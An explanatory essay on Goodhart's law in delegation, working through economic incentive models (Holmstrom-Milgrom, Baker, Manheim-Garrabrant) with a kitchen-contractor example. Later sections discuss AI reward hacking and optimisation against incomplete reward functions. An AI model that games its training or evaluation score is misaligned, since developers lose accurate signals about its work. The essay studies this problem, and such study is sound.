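# Goodhart's law in delegation: how scoring delegates on measurable outcomes causes harm, and what helps besides better metrics

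## What it means to score a delegate on measurable outcomes

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical measure tends to become a worse guide once somebody uses it to control the behaviour it measures. The British economist Charles Goodhart named the law in 1975, half in jest, in a discussion of monetary policy. Writers on management, education and artificial intelligence have since applied it to delegation more generally. People and institutions that delegate work cannot see everything that matters about it, so they reward the part they can count. The people doing the work then shift their effort towards that part, sometimes to the detriment of the rest.

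A kitchen renovation illustrates most of the terms. A homeowner hires a contractor and wants a sound kitchen within a reasonable time, care over details, and honest advice. Because anyone can check the finishing date but nobody can put a number on care or honesty, the homeowner offers a bonus for every day the contractor saves.

The homeowner is the *principal*, the person or body that somebody else works for. The contractor is the *delegate*. Economists say "agent", but "delegate" fits an employee, a hospital or an AI system equally well. The *true objective* is everything the homeowner wants from the job, whether or not anyone measures it. The finishing date is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the true objective, and it becomes a *score* when the homeowner ties the bonus to it.

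In the simplest contract the contractor receives αx + β, where x is the number of days saved, β is a fixed fee and α is the bonus per day, or *incentive strength*. If the homeowner offers £200 a day, α is 200; if α is zero, the contractor earns the same fee whenever the job finishes. *Optimisation pressure*, which is separate from incentive strength, is how hard and how ably the delegate searches for ways to raise the score. Of two contractors offered the same £200 a day, one might start earlier in the morning, while the other works out that no one will ever look at the waterproofing behind the tiles and leaves it out. Economists call the second response *gaming*, which means raising the score by actions that do not serve the true objective. Gaming is possible because of *distortion*, the gap between the actions that raise the score and those that serve the true objective.

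The example comes from the economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom. In their version, the unmeasurable qualities are courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), they ask why bonuses for finishing on time are uncommon in home remodelling, where delays are frequent and can badly disrupt a household, but common in commercial construction. Their explanation is that commercial construction is more standardised, so the buyer can specify and monitor quality as well as speed. They prove that in a simple model of the home job, the best contract pays a fixed sum. They also mention a more mundane explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design and each change would void the deadline.

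### Why principals score at all

If the homeowner could watch all the work and understand it, she could pay the contractor directly for the right actions. But she has her own job, and even if she stayed home, she couldn't judge the work well as it went on. She hired a contractor because the contractor knows more than she does about joists and drains. Outcomes appeal to principals like her in large part because they can tell whether a job was late without knowing what a good delegate should do each day.

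The principal might prefer to tie pay to the true objective, but Holmstrom and Milgrom's model shows why she often can't. In the model, pay can depend only on certain signals, and the principal's benefit need not be one of them. The homeowner, for example, may not learn for eight years what the waterproofing was worth. The textbook remedy for a delegate who does not mind risk is to hand over the whole gain from the work, so that the delegate bears every consequence of doing it badly. Holmstrom and Milgrom, crediting George Baker, note that this remedy fails when nobody observes the gain well enough to hand it over.

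A principal can also observe things that she cannot write into an enforceable contract. By the second week the homeowner may know that her contractor is slapdash, but a clause that promises "due care" gives a judge very little to check, whereas a completion date is easy to check. Economists call facts like the contractor's carelessness observable but not verifiable. The problem persists even when Holmstrom and Milgrom assume perfect enforcement and contracts that use everything anyone can observe, because some of what matters leaves no usable evidence.

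Developers of AI systems face a version of the same gap. A developer can read an answer and recognise it as evasive. But training requires a score for each of a very large number of answers, and usually no person reads them all. The program that produces the scores may fail to capture a quality that people recognise case by case.

### Where the idea comes from

In the early 1970s, central banks were looking for something they could steer to control inflation. Each picked the measure of the money supply that had the most stable past relationship to national income. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and other disturbances of 1973 and 1974 would account for some of that, but Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

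At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart proposed that a pattern in past statistics will tend to "collapse" when policymakers start to lean on it as a means of control. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference and published the papers in 1976, traces the first reference to the law to his paper *Problems of Monetary Management*. The paper, which reappeared in a 1984 book, deals with the system of monetary control that Britain introduced in 1971. McIntyre (2000), in a note on the law's history, quotes a reference book's explanation that financial institutions can "easily devise new types of financial assets", so a bank that faces limits on one kind of money can create another.

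Goodhart himself calls the sentence a humorous, throwaway line that rested on "limited empirical observation". He contrasts it with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's more developed argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships estimated under the old policy mislead. But he thinks his own version is broader in one respect. The principal can also have a stake in a flattering score, because authorities that have set a target want to show that they met it, and may change their own conduct or ignore manipulation to claim success.

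Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law concerns regularities that are statistically real but depend heavily on the institutions of their period.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a harsher claim about social statistics. He argued that the more heavily decision-makers rely on a quantitative social indicator, the greater the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the social process it was supposed to monitor. He had presented a version of his paper, *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976), in Hungary in May 1974, more than a year before the Sydney conference, so it is hard to say which man was first. Both had predecessors. Campbell's reference list includes a 1956 article by V. F. Ridgway on the "dysfunctional consequences" of performance measures, along with work on Soviet factory managers and on police who misreported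 crime.

Management scholar Steven Kerr's 1975 article *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, later updated as Kerr (1995), collects cases in which an organisation rewards behaviour it wants to discourage and fails to reward the behaviour it wants. One insurer tried to measure how accurately its staff paid surgical claims by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers complained but overpaid customers mostly kept quiet, so new employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

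In another case, which Kerr added in the update, psychiatrists in Broward County, Florida, who examined elderly or disabled people for the courts earned $325 if they judged the person incapacitated and $125 if they did not. Of 598 proceedings that began and ended in 1993, 570 (about 95 per cent) resulted in a finding of incapacity. This fits Kerr's argument but falls well short of proving it, because families may bring mostly clear cases to court, and Kerr gives no comparable rate for a county with a flat fee.

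The wording most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is later than all of these. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an article about the audit of British universities. McIntyre points out that she was following an earlier essay by Keith Hoskin. One of her examples is the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes one student from another.

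The kitchen example shows how the four claims differ, though writers often treat them as interchangeable. Suppose quick jobs had tended to be good jobs, because well-organised contractors did both. Goodhart's claim is that this pattern will tend to fail once homeowners pay for speed. Strathern's is that the finishing date no longer helps anyone tell a good contractor from a bad one. Campbell adds that the kitchens themselves get worse, and so do the records, as contractors declare jobs "finished" with the sockets still hanging from the wall. Kerr's claim requires no earlier correlation and no decay, because his homeowner was paying for the wrong thing from the first day.

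Strathern's sentence, though popular, is in one way the least helpful of the four for thinking about delegation. In the contractor's case, the date can remain an accurate measure of timeliness to the end while the waterproofing suffers. A principal who checks only whether the measure is still accurate will find nothing wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, reserve the term "Goodhart's law" for cases in which further optimisation of a metric becomes ineffective or harmful, and they distinguish four variants. Much of the disagreement over how general the law is comes from people having different versions in mind.

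### Paying a delegate and training one

A person offered a bonus already has aims. The contractor wants money, probably also wants a decent reputation, and may simply like good joinery. The bonus changes what pays but leaves the other motives in place, though it may outweigh them. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume in their model that people will willingly do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage, and within that amount will divide their attention as the principal asks. Kerr also accepts that some employees will care about doing the job well without any formal reward, although he calls the employer in that case "only a fortunate bystander".

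Scoring can also determine which delegates remain. Suppose an agency starts with a hundred contractors and drops the slowest from its list each year. Even if no contractor changes how they work or knows about the rule, the agency is selecting for whatever makes contractors finish early. After a few years, the list will contain gifted organisers and habitual corner-cutters, in proportions that depend on how common each type was at the start and how much time each saves.

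Training goes further, because the score changes the delegate itself. In reinforcement learning, a common method for training AI systems, the system tries actions and receives a numerical reward for the results. A program then adjusts the system's internal settings to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Nobody specifies how the system should earn the reward. If skipping the waterproofing earns more of it, training strengthens whatever in the system leads to skipping it, whether or not the system wants money or approval. When an AI system games the signal its developers use to train or test it, this is usually called *reward hacking*.

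Once the scoring stops, a contractor on a flat fee has no further reason to rush, but a trained system keeps the habits that the score produced, even in work that nobody scores.

A case can involve machine learning without being of the training kind. Lenders use learned scoring algorithms to allocate consumer credit, and *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) analyses what happens when the people being scored can manipulate the data. In that case the algorithm does the scoring, and the people it scores have aims of their own, much like the contractor.

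### Failures that look similar

Plenty of delegated work goes wrong for reasons that have little to do with proxies, and the remedies differ.

Bad luck can make a score misleading. If rain delays a delivery and the job runs over, a careful contractor loses the bonus. Such noise is unfair, and a contractor who dislikes risk will want a higher fee to accept it, but it does not favour careless work over careful work, and it averages out over many jobs. Distortion remains however many jobs are scored. Scoring a hundred kitchens on speed gives a very precise estimate of how fast the contractor is, but no information about the waterproofing.

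Delegates can also do poor work because they are incompetent. If a contractor doesn't know how to seal a shower, teaching him will improve the work. When the score is the problem, more skill can make things worse, because a more skilled contractor finds more ways to save a day.

A reward system that looks like a failure sometimes does what the rewarder wants. Kerr lists four causes of bad reward systems: a fascination with "objective" criteria, too much attention to highly visible behaviour, hypocrisy, and a concern for morality or fairness over efficiency. In the hypocritical cases, the organisation is getting what it wants, whatever it says in public. *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (Boettger and Greer, 1994) argues, more charitably, that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a reward that looks foolish given one goal may be a sensible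 way of serving the other. An outsider who diagnoses a proxy failure is therefore also making a claim about what the principal wants, which may be wrong.

The last case is the delegate who would betray the principal under any score. A contractor who steals the copper pipes would also steal them on a flat fee. A rough test is whether the harm would have occurred without the bonus. If so, the homeowner has chosen the wrong person, and redesigning the bonus won't fix that. The test is less reliable for a trained delegate. An AI system may behave badly long after the reward is gone, which makes it look like the thief even though the reward caused the behavior.

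## How a score draws effort away from what it leaves out

For a long time, economists modelled the delegate as having a single task and choosing only how much of it to do. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives the standard result that the best bonus rate is 1/(1 + rσ²c″), where r is the delegate's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance in the outcome due to luck, and c″ is how fast the marginal burden of effort grows. In this model, risk is the only reason to set the rate below 1. A delegate who doesn't mind risk has r = 0, so the rate is 1 and he keeps every pound he adds.

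That formula has no term for the waterproofing behind the tiles. Gibbons writes that, to his "continuing embarrassment", the model cannot even express the title of Kerr's article on rewarding A while hoping for B. If risk were the main limit on incentive pay, as the model implies, such pay should be weaker where outcomes are more uncertain, but *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) reports that empirical research has given this prediction little support. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes moving from models of this kind to ones in which employees have several tasks and firms rely on much besides pay.

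### One signal, several kinds of effort

Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1991 multitask model starts with a list of efforts, t = (t₁, …, tₙ). The kitchen example needs only two, where t₁ is the time the contractor spends on finishing early and t₂ is the time he spends on care. Their combined burden on him is C(t), which covers fatigue, boredom and the other jobs he could be doing. His efforts bring the homeowner a benefit B(t) and produce a signal x = μ(t) + ε, where μ(t) is the average result of those efforts and ε is noise. She pays αx + β, as before.

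To the contractor, this contract is worth

αμ(t) + β − C(t) − ½rα²σ².

The last term is a risk premium, the amount he would give up to receive his average pay for certain. The homeowner expects to keep B(t) − αμ(t) − β. When the two are added the payments cancel, which leaves the joint surplus:

B(t) − C(t) − ½rα²σ².

The fixed fee β drops out because it only determines how the homeowner and the contractor split the surplus. Whatever their bargaining power, both can gain by moving to the α that maximizes the surplus. But the homeowner sets α, and the contractor then chooses t to suit himself.

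### Why paying for one task taxes the others

If another hour on the schedule earns the contractor £30 and another hour on the joints earns him £20, he works on the schedule. He keeps moving hours from the joints to the schedule until the two returns are equal or the joints get no time. In the model's terms, he works on each task i until its reward, αᵢ, equals the cost of a little more effort on it, Cᵢ.

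When hours are interchangeable, the strain of his work, C(t₁ + t₂), depends only on his total hours, so an extra hour is equally tiring on either task. He therefore spends time on a task only if an extra hour there pays at least as much as an extra hour on the other. Care pays him nothing, so he spends time on it only if timeliness also pays nothing.

Most tasks compete for effort less than that. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a teacher's pupils take tests of basic skills, but no test captures how well they think. Let t₁ be her effort on basic skills and t₂ her effort on teaching them to think. She does some of the second for its own sake, up to the point where a little more would be a burden, so its marginal cost to her, C₂, is zero. If a bonus raises t₁, she must adjust t₂ to keep C₂ at zero, and each extra unit of t₁ changes t₂ by −C₁₂/C₂₂. C₁₂ measures how much work on one task adds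 to the marginal cost of the other. When it is positive, the tasks are substitutes, and the bonus reduces her effort on teaching pupils to think.

Some invented numbers illustrate the size of the effect. Let the teacher's cost be ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 3(t₁ + t₂), where the final term is the satisfaction she gets from teaching. With no bonus, she puts 2 units of effort into each task. With a bonus of 1.5 per unit of basic skills, she puts 4 units into basic skills and 1 into the other task. Her total effort rises from 4 to 5, so a visitor to the school would see a harder-working teacher and higher test scores.

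Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus for this case:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

The numerator is the value of a little more basic skill, B₁, minus the value of the thinking it displaces. The denominator is the earlier correction for risk. If a unit of either task is worth 3 to the school and the teacher doesn't mind risk, the best bonus is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. A school that overlooked the second task would offer 3. The teacher would then stop teaching thinking, and the joint surplus would be 18, the same as with no bonus. At the best rate, it would be 19.5.

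If a unit of thinking is worth more than twice a unit of basic skills, the formula gives a negative bonus, even though basic skills are valuable. But if the school fined teachers for good scores, they would lower their pupils' marks, which they can do without any loss to themselves, so the school sets the bonus at zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this reasoning to build cases in which a principal should pay nothing for a useful activity that she can measure perfectly.

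Rewarding the measured task increases effort on the unmeasured one when the two are complements, that is, when C₁₂ is negative. For example, pupils who read fluently may be easier to teach to argue. Suppose the interaction term in the example is −½t₁t₂, and the satisfaction term is smaller so that the teacher again starts at 2 and 2. The same bonus of 1.5 then raises her effort to 4 on basic skills and 3 on thinking. The best bonus rate rises to 4.5, which is more than basic skills are worth on their own, because the bonus also increases the effort she puts into teaching thinking. The case for test-based pay therefore depends partly on the sign of C₁₂, which may well differ between a reading class and a history class. Holmström's advice is "Don't incentivize competing tasks," according to MIT Sloan's account of the Nobel lecture.

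### The home contractor

Proposition 1 of the 1991 paper is the result behind the fixed fee for home remodelling. It assumes the harsh case, in which hours are interchangeable. It also assumes that care is essential, so a kitchen finished with no care is worth nothing, however early it is done, and B(t₁, 0) = 0. Finally, it assumes that the contractor is willing to do some work for a flat fee, which means that his cost is lowest at some number of hours, T, however he divides them.

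The proof compares the possible bonuses.

With α = 0, the contractor works T hours and divides them as the homeowner asks. The homeowner picks the best division, which has a positive value, and the surplus is that value minus C(T).

With α > 0, moving an hour from care to timeliness raises his pay without raising his cost, so he moves every hour. Care falls to zero, and so does the value of the kitchen. That leaves only his cost, which is at least C(T), and any risk premium, so the surplus is at most −C(T), which is lower than under the fixed fee.

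If α < 0, he avoids the measured task and works at most T hours, all on care. The homeowner could have asked for that under the fixed fee, so she gains nothing from the penalty.

The best linear contract therefore has α = 0. This argument doesn't depend on the contractor's attitude to risk or on noise in the signal, so the homeowner would do best to ignore the hours saved even with a perfect record of them.

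The size of the bonus made no difference either, since even a penny a day is enough to make this contractor abandon care completely. That is an extreme setting, and real contractors don't respond that way. When tasks compete only in part, the teacher's formula is the better guide, and the best bonus is smaller but not necessarily zero.

The proof depends most on the assumption that the contractor will willingly work some hours without a bonus. Economists who study a single task usually assume that nobody will, and Holmstrom and Milgrom explain that this is harmless there because the amount of unpaid effort doesn't affect the answer. With two tasks, it matters a great deal. If the contractor dislikes work from the first hour, he does nothing for a flat fee and works only on speed for a speed bonus, so the kitchen is worth nothing under either contract and the homeowner has no reason to hire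 him. The fixed wage does better because the delegate is willing to do some work without a bonus, and its advantage is only as large as that willingness. He must also be willing to take direction, because if he would rather tile than seal, he will do more tiling for a flat fee than she wants.

The other strong assumption is that care is essential. If a kitchen built without care is still worth something, the surplus drops as soon as the bonus rises above zero, because care disappears. A larger bonus may bring enough extra speed to make up for the loss, so the homeowner should offer either no bonus or a large one. A small bonus is the worst choice because it drives out care and adds little speed.

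Holmstrom and Milgrom see the same pattern in factories, where piece rates are fairly rare and tend to come with close monitoring of quality. They warn against rewarding individual projects when people also contribute to a team in ways that are hard to assess. They apply the same reasoning to who should own equipment and how to group tasks into jobs.

### Distortion as an angle

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor example, the damage arises because tasks compete for the contractor's hours. A score can also do damage when the delegate has time for everything, by rewarding actions in the wrong proportions. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe an early model by the economist George Baker, from about the same time, in which the proxy is accurate in some circumstances and inaccurate in others. The delegate can tell which is which and puts effort in at the wrong moments. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal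 Incentive Contracts* (Baker 2002) reduces the quality of a performance measure to its distortion and its risk.

Gibbons gives a version with two actions, a₁ and a₂. The true value of the work is f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ and the score is g₁a₁ + g₂a₂, each with some noise added. These sums can be written f·a and g·a, where f = (f₁, f₂) is how much each action helps the principal and g = (g₁, g₂) is how much each raises the score. The burden of effort on the delegate is ½a₁² + ½a₂², so effort on one action doesn't make the other harder. Gibbons points out that this excludes competition for attention, so any loss must have another cause.

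Let b be the bonus per unit of score, called α above. A risk-neutral delegate increases each action until its marginal cost equals the marginal bonus, so a₁ = bg₁ and a₂ = bg₂. The vector f gives the direction of effort the principal wants, and g gives the direction the score rewards. The delegate's effort follows g, and changing the size of the bonus changes the amount of effort but not its direction.

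The surplus is b(f·g) − ½b²|g|², where |g| is the length of the arrow g. It is largest at

b* = f·g / |g|² = (|f| / |g|) cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the arrows. The ratio of lengths is a matter of scale: if the delegate can raise the score cheaply by actions that add little value, the rate should be low. The cosine measures alignment. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, follow Baker in using the angle itself as the measure of distortion.

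Substituting b* back in gives a surplus of ½|f|²cos²θ. A principal who could dictate the actions would get ½|f|², so the best bonus achieves a share cos²θ of that surplus, provided actions can be negative as well as positive. Gibbons's examples are special cases. If both actions matter and the score counts only one, the angle is 45 degrees and half the surplus is lost. If one action matters and the score also counts a useless one, the angle and the loss are the same, but this time the loss occurs because the delegate wastes effort. If the score counts only the useless action, the arrows are at right angles and the best bonus is zero.

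### A bonus in numbers

In the kitchen, let a₁ be effort spent organising the trades so that nobody waits, and a₂ effort spent closing up walls before anyone tests the pipes. Both save days, so the score is a₁ + a₂. Each unit of a₁ adds 3 to the value the homeowner gets and each unit of a₂ subtracts 1, so the true value is 3a₁ − a₂. Neither effort can be negative.

A bonus rate of b leads the contractor to set a₁ = a₂ = b. The score is then 2b, the value is 3b − b = 2b, the cost of his effort is b², and the surplus is 2b − b².

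| Arrangement | a₁ | a₂ | Score | True value | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| b = 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| b = 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| b = 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| b = 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 9 | −3 |
| Full control | 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The surplus peaks at 1 when b = 1 and turns negative beyond b = 2, while the score keeps rising. If the fixed fee just lets the contractor break even, the homeowner bears that loss, because the fee must cover effort that costs more than it is worth. If she could watch and direct the work, she would ask for 3 units of organising and no hurried walls, for a surplus of 4.5. The best bonus gets her less than a quarter of that. The angle between (3, −1) and (1, 1) is about 63 degrees.

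The turn at b = 1 occurs because, beyond that rate, the delegate works harder than the work is worth. Even a perfectly aligned score would have a best rate for this reason. Distortion lowers the peak, which is 1 when it could have been 4.5.

The true value, before subtracting the cost of effort, equals the score in every row with a bonus. A homeowner who compared the two across many contractors on different bonuses would find a perfect correlation and might conclude that she had an excellent measure. She lacks the evidence in the last row, which shows that a score of 3 can come from a contractor who creates a surplus of 4.5 as well as from one who creates 0.75. Her bonus only ever produces the smaller surplus.

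### Distortion and noise

Gibbons credits Baker with clearing up a confusion about correlation. A measure's value depends on the actions it induces, and a measure can correlate with the goal without inducing the right ones. For example, a division's accounting earnings and its parent company's share price may move together because the business cycle affects both. But a manager whose pay depends on earnings still has reason to neglect the long-term work that the share price reflects.

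Kaarbøe and Olsen's formula, b* = f·g / (|g|² + rσ²), includes risk as a separate term, rσ². If the kitchen score has a noise variance (σ²) of 2 and the contractor has a risk aversion (r) of 1, the best rate and the surplus both fall from 1 to 0.5. Better records could at most bring the surplus back to 1.

Suppose the homeowner had a score that tracked 3a₁ − a₂ but was just as noisy. The best rate would be about 0.8 and the surplus about 3.7. Even with five times that variance, the surplus would be about 2.1, twice what the distorted score yields with no noise. In this example, she would do better to pay on a rough impression of the whole job than on a precise measure of days, if she could find a way to do so. With a smaller angle or a more risk-averse contractor, the ranking could reverse.

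Noise and distortion can still call for similar contracts. In a footnote, Holmstrom and Milgrom replace random error in the measure with manipulation by a delegate who spends resources on it. They show that for a suitable cost of manipulation, the best incentives are the same. A weak bonus is therefore not enough to tell whether the principal was worried about luck or gaming.

### Is a straight line the right contract?

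All of this assumes linear pay, the same amount for every extra unit of score. James Mirrlees showed in 1974 that in the one-task model a step can do better. The delegate gets a good wage unless the result is disastrous, in which case he is punished severely. He almost always gets the good wage, so he bears little risk, and fear of the punishment keeps him working.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's defence rests on a second unrealistic assumption, that the delegate chooses his effort only once. They had shown in 1987 that if he instead adjusts it continuously as results come in, the best contract under their assumptions about risk and noise is linear in the final total. He then works at a constant rate, so the two simplifications cancel out. They think the model suits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year.

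Gibbons thinks the conditions for that result are very strong, and he draws a different lesson from it. If a delegate can watch his own total, a bonus for passing a hurdle invites gaming, because he stops working once he has passed it. At H.J. Heinz, division managers earned bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. They produced steady growth by shifting the dates of shipments and paying for services before receiving them, at some cost to the company. *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) gives a related reason to avoid curved pay schemes. If a delegate can freely gamble with his output, pay that rises ever more steeply rewards gambling. If he is also risk-neutral and protected by limited liability, linear pay maximises profit.

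*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) offers a more recent defence of linear pay. It considers a principal who knows the average score that each level of effort produces on several tasks, but not how widely scores vary around that average. She wants the contract with the best worst case. Under linear pay, her expected bill depends only on the averages, so the variation can't hurt her. For any other contract, Zuo draws the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the payment curve, and finds the effort at which this concave curve exceeds the delegate's cost by the most. A linear contract that touches the concave curve at that point induces that effort. Under some distribution of scores, the original contract induces the same effort and costs the principal as much, so it cannot have a better worst case.

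Zuo's delegate dislikes doing even the first unit of work, so he does no work for a fixed wage. The theorem gives a reason to prefer straight bonuses to crooked ones, but it has no bearing on whether the homeowner should offer a bonus at all.

When the principal can observe several outcomes, there are also arguments for nonlinear pay. MacDonald and Marx (2001), in *Adverse Specialization*, study tasks that compete for the delegate's effort but are worth more to the principal together. The best pay scheme makes the delegate see the tasks as complements by reserving large rewards for success on several at once. That requires some signal of success on each task, which the home contractor's client doesn't have. In the model in Bond and Gomes (2009), *Multitask principal-agent problems*, delegates concentrate their effort on too few tasks, and the best schemes are generally "fragile", so that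 a small change in conditions can upset them.

### Later periods and unknown actions

Paying a fixed wage may not remove the incentive to raise the score. Kaarbøe and Olsen observe that teachers can have reasons to teach to the test even when this year's pay doesn't depend on it, because good results suggest talent and may lead to a rise or a better class later. Their two-period model combines these career motives with the *ratchet effect*, in which a good result today leads to a tougher standard tomorrow. The principal can adjust the bonus to cancel both if the score is perfectly aligned and the delegate doesn't mind risk. She can't do this with a distorted score, because the bonus and the career motives push effort in different directions.

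Baker's main lesson, that better alignment justifies a stronger bonus and yields a larger surplus, still holds in their basic model. But it can fail when the principal also sees an informal sign of quality that she cannot put in a contract. If the hope of promotion already leads the delegate to put too much effort into impressing people with quality, the distortion in a score that counts only quantity can help by drawing some of that effort back. Proposition 1 leaves out such motives, so its contractor is indifferent between tasks when paid a flat fee. An actual contractor on a flat fee may be thinking about the photographs he can show his next client.

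The formulas also require the principal to know a good deal about the delegate. The right bonus for the teacher depended on how much thinking each unit of basic skills displaced, which payslips don't show. The kitchen calculation requires a complete list of the actions that raise the score. Suppose the contractor discovers that he can also leave out the waterproofing, which saves 2 days per unit of effort and reduces the value to the homeowner by 3. If she still believes that b = 1 is best, he now sets a₁ = 1, a₂ = 1 and a₃ = 2. The score rises from 2 to 6, the true value falls from 2 to −4, and the surplus falls from 1 to −7. If she had known about the third action, she would have paid no bonus.

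According to Zuo, the economist Gabriel Carroll proved in 2015 that linear contracts give the principal the best worst-case outcome when she knows only some of the actions open to the delegate. In Carroll's model, she pays the delegate a share of the output she cares about, so an unexpected action that earns the delegate more must also benefit her. A bonus for days saved doesn't protect the homeowner in this way, because it rewards only speed.

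## Why stronger optimisation can make the true outcome worse

In the kitchen example, the homeowner set the optimisation pressure when she chose the bonus. But the pressure can also increase while the bonus stays the same, if the delegate gets better at raising the score. A contractor may learn from earlier jobs, or an agency may pick him out of a hundred for his record. Developers may train an AI system on the score for longer. Whether the true outcome then improves, stalls or gets worse depends on how the score differs from the true objective.

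### Four ways for the link to break

The four variants that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish differ in what breaks the link between a measure and its purpose.

Noise causes *regressional* Goodhart. Suppose an agency gives a hundred contractors a trial job and hires the one with the best score. The score reflects both skill and luck, such as an unusually straight wall, so choosing the top scorer selects for both. The winner will usually be good, but less good than the trial suggested.

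The size of the disappointment is easy to calculate. Let V be a contractor's true value and X the error in the score, so that the score is U = V + X. If V and X are independent and normally distributed (the bell curve) with mean zero, the expected value of a contractor who scores u is

u × Var(V) / [Var(V) + Var(X)],

a special case of a formula in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If both variances are 1, a score of 4 predicts a value of 2. An agency that expected 4 will be disappointed. But a score of 6 predicts 3, so harder selection still finds better contractors and does no harm.

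Manheim and Garrabrant write that no inexact measure can avoid this effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of AI agents, calls it the easiest variant to beat, because a principal who knows how noisy the score is can discount the score accordingly. The two claims are compatible because discounting corrects the agency's expectations but doesn't help it find a better contractor.

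*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when pressure pushes the work outside the range in which the measure was a good guide. Among kitchen projects that take six to twelve weeks, the quicker ones may well be better organised, but a contractor who finishes in three weeks has probably tiled over wet plaster. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two causes: the principal may have fitted too simple a rule to ordinary cases, or the world may work differently at the extremes. Either way, the ordinary cases give her little warning.

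In *causal* Goodhart, someone acts on a measure that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. Good management leads firms both to answer the phone quickly and to build sound kitchens. If the agency requires every firm to answer within three rings, firms will answer faster, but their kitchens will be no better.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a delegate who has his own aims and knows how the principal will score him. For example, a contractor who earns a bonus for each day he saves against his own estimate can add three weeks to the estimate. Manheim and Garrabrant call one form of this the cobra effect, after a story they treat as doubtful, in which the British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

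The variants often occur together. The simple regressional error described above cannot make stronger optimisation harmful on its own, so any explanation of real losses must include another cause.

### When the scored part uses up the rest

One such ingredient is a shared resource. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world but can describe only some of them to a robot. More of any attribute is better for her, but all of them draw on limited resources. The robot maximises a score that depends only on the attributes she described.

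For example, suppose a delegate has 10 units of resources and puts s₁ units into what the score counts and s₂ into what it leaves out. The true value is ln s₁ + ln s₂, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before, and the true value falls without limit as either amount approaches zero.

| s₁ (the score) | s₂ | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
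| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

The delegate first puts the 8 idle units into s₁, which benefits the principal. After that, he can raise the score only by taking resources from s₂. Raising s₁ from 9 to 9.9 cancels the principal's entire gain. Raising it from 9.9 to 9.99 increases the score by less than 1 per cent and lowers the principal's outcome by another 2.3. Someone who checked only while idle units remained would have concluded that the score was an excellent guide to the principal's outcome. The best division, 5 and 5, gives the principal 3.22.

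Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two theorems about this process. The first is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute the score omits is at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could still raise the score by reducing that attribute a little.

That need not be a disaster, since the minimum might be tolerable. The second theorem gives two conditions under which optimising any incomplete score eventually pushes true utility below any given level. The first is that, for every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact, meaning closed and not stretching to infinity. Loosely, a big enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or bad. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

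Removing either condition changes the result. If the true value were s₁ + s₂, each unit the delegate moved would raise s₁ by as much as it lowered s₂, so the total would stay at 10 however many units he moved. If a building inspector never let s₂ fall below 1, the delegate would stop at (9, 1) and the principal would still get a true value of 2.20.

The first condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility added by a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. The condition holds if each sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, provided that total utility and total resource use are each the sum of separate contributions from each attribute, and that the resources needed for a further unit never shrink to nothing. They also simulate a content recommender whose designers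 care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of these are used as the score, the designers gain at first but end up worse off than they began.

The home contractor in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also has to divide a limited resource, but he stops taking care as soon as the bonus rises above zero. Here the true outcome improves before it gets worse, so the damage is harder to catch.

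### How good would a score have to be?

A principal might hope for a score that never misleads in this way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define one. They call a complete way of acting a *policy*. Let J₁(π) be the average true reward from policy π, and J₂(π) its average score. The score is *hackable* if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

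J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π′ to π would then raise the score and lower the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the score is *unhackable*, and a delegate who raises it never lowers the true reward.

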